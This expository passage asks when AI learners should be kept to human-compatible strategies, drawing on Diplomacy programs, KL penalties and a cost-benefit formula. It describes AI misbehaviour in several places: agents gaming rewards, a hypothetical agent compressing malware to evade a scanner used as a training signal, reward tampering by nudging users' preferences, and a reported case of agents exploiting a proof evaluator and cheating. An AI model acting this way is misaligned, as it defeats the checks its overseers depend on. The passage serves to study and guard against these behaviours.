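An earlier program, DORA, learned Diplomacy from self-play without human games. It became better than people at a two-player version, where there is nobody to cooperate with, but played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained a new program, Diplodocus, with a KL penalty for departing from a policy that imitates human players. During self-play, they varied the strength of the penalty, so that some simulated players stuck closely to human habits and others mostly tried to score points. In real games, Diplodocus assumed its opponents were a similar mixture, but chose most of its own moves with a very weak penalty. This left it fairly free to play unusual moves, as long as they worked against players who behaved roughly like people.

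The researchers tested four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so the average is about 14%. The table also gives results from separate games between programs.

| Program | Use of human games | Score against other programs | Score with people | Rank among 43 regular players |
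|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout training | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some simulated players | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained against imitations of people | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI | Started from imitation, then no penalty | 15% | Not tested | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The scores from games with people have standard errors of three or four percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't prove Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. Its advantage over DORA is much clearer. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

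DNVI's result suggests that starting from human play isn't enough. DNVI and DORA both moved away from human play during training, and when the researchers gave the programs the same search method, these two did far worse than Diplodocus-High against programs that play like people.

AlphaStar had a similar penalty, mainly to help it explore. In Diplomacy the penalty also specifies part of the goal, which is to do well in games with people. A convention that people don't share doesn't help in those games, even if it works perfectly between programs.

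### Remove the limits, keep them, or improve the objective

Sutton's bitter lesson, that human limits hold learners back as computation grows, is an argument for removing those limits. Bakhtin and colleagues accept a version of this for two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computation and memory.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that Move 37 was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. With a faulty reward, a stronger search can make the result worse, as it did with five of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies. Diplomacy is a different kind of exception. Its scoring rules are exact, but more self-play still wouldn't teach a program human conventions. A defender of the bitter lesson could answer that DORA trained in the wrong environment and should have practised with people. That is probably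 right, but people can't play nearly as many games as self-play requires.

One argument for restricting a learner to strategies people can follow is that when a strategy nobody understands gets a high score, people can't always tell whether it is a discovery or exploits a fault in the reward. Developers usually correct the reward once they notice a learner gaming it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this assumes that someone notices the gaming, that the correction doesn't break something else, that the developers can replace the system, and that they do so before it causes serious harm.

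Using a detector as part of the reward can make gaming harder to notice. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software. A scanner would probably detect the software at first, but if the scanner's output also served as a training signal, the agent might learn to compress the software so that the scanner missed it. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

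An overseer who approves only what they understand will reject discoveries along with gaming. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could consult a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on results. This would allow more strategies, but it could let gaming back in. For example, traders might notice that a loan summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly bet on a high score, without telling the overseer why.

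Krakovna and colleagues would put the effort into better objectives, and the formula for the reference-model penalty shows why this is attractive. Suppose a proof and a trick each have a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.05$, the model produces each about half the time. Changing $\beta$ can't make the proof more likely than the trick, because it always affects both equally. If the developers instead fix the verifier so that the trick gets a reward of 0, the proof's probability rises to 99.8% and the trick's falls to about two in a billion.

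But somebody has to find the trick before they can fix the verifier. A system may also be able to change the objective itself, which Krakovna and colleagues call *reward tampering*. For example, a traffic system meant to satisfy its users could do so by nudging them to prefer destinations that are easier to reach. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that people's ability to specify tasks has to keep up with learners' ability to find new solutions. If it falls behind, a restriction may be the only protection against a fault that nobody has found yet.

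### Deciding a particular case

Suppose a learner may return unfamiliar solutions that score well, and a share $g$ of them are good. A good one gains $G$ compared with the familiar solution, and a bad one loses $L$ if people use it. A check catches a share $c$ of the bad ones before use and never rejects a good one. Allowing unfamiliar solutions then pays off on average if

$$g\,G > (1-g)(1-c)\,L.$$

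Suppose 90% of the solutions a learner finds are good ($g = 0.9$), each good solution gains 1 ($G = 1$), and a check catches 99% of the bad ones. An unrestricted search then gives a net gain on average as long as the loss from a bad solution that passes the check is less than 900 times the gain from a good one. If the check catches only half of the bad solutions, the limit falls to 18 times.

The value of $c$ depends on how exact the verifier is. It is close to 1 for a method of multiplying matrices and lower for a test suite, and it tends to fall when a learner trains against the check. Even checks in formal mathematics can have flaws. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a group of DeepMind agents working on problems from a collection called Formal Conjectures. One agent found an exploit in the system that evaluated their answers, and cheating emerged in the group and continued until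 other agents challenged it.

If people can quickly undo a bad solution and return to the old one, $L$ is small. AlphaEvolve could search freely for a multiplication method because people could check the result before using it. But an agent that sends emails or moves a patient's arm while it learns acts before anyone can check what it has learned, so it also needs limits on what it can do during training.

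If people have to understand the result or work with it, a solution they can't follow isn't a good one, even when it passes the check. This lowers $g$ for unfamiliar solutions, so it becomes more worthwhile to restrict the learner to human ways of doing things. Diplodocus needed human conventions for this reason, and R1 needed readable reasoning. For the same reason, a bank that has to explain its decisions needs reasons that a customer can examine.

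| Case | How exact is the verifier? | Can people undo a bad solution? | Must people understand it or work with it? | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices | Exact | Yes | No | None needed |
| Playing Go to win | Exact | Yes | No | Only the rules |
| Diplomacy with people | Exact for the score | Yes | Yes | Stay compatible with human play |
| Repairing software | Incomplete tests | Usually, before release | Yes, to maintain it | Protect the tests and review the code |
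| Deciding on loans | Past decisions, which may be unfair | Only partly | Yes | Limit the information used and require reasons |
| Caring for a patient | Misses some kinds of harm | Often not | Yes | Hard limits on force, and approval for new actions |

Software repair is the least clear case because the answers conflict. A developer could let the model try any repair in an isolated copy of the program, but prevent it from changing the tests and have a person read the code before release. This would still allow the model to find an unexpected repair that works.
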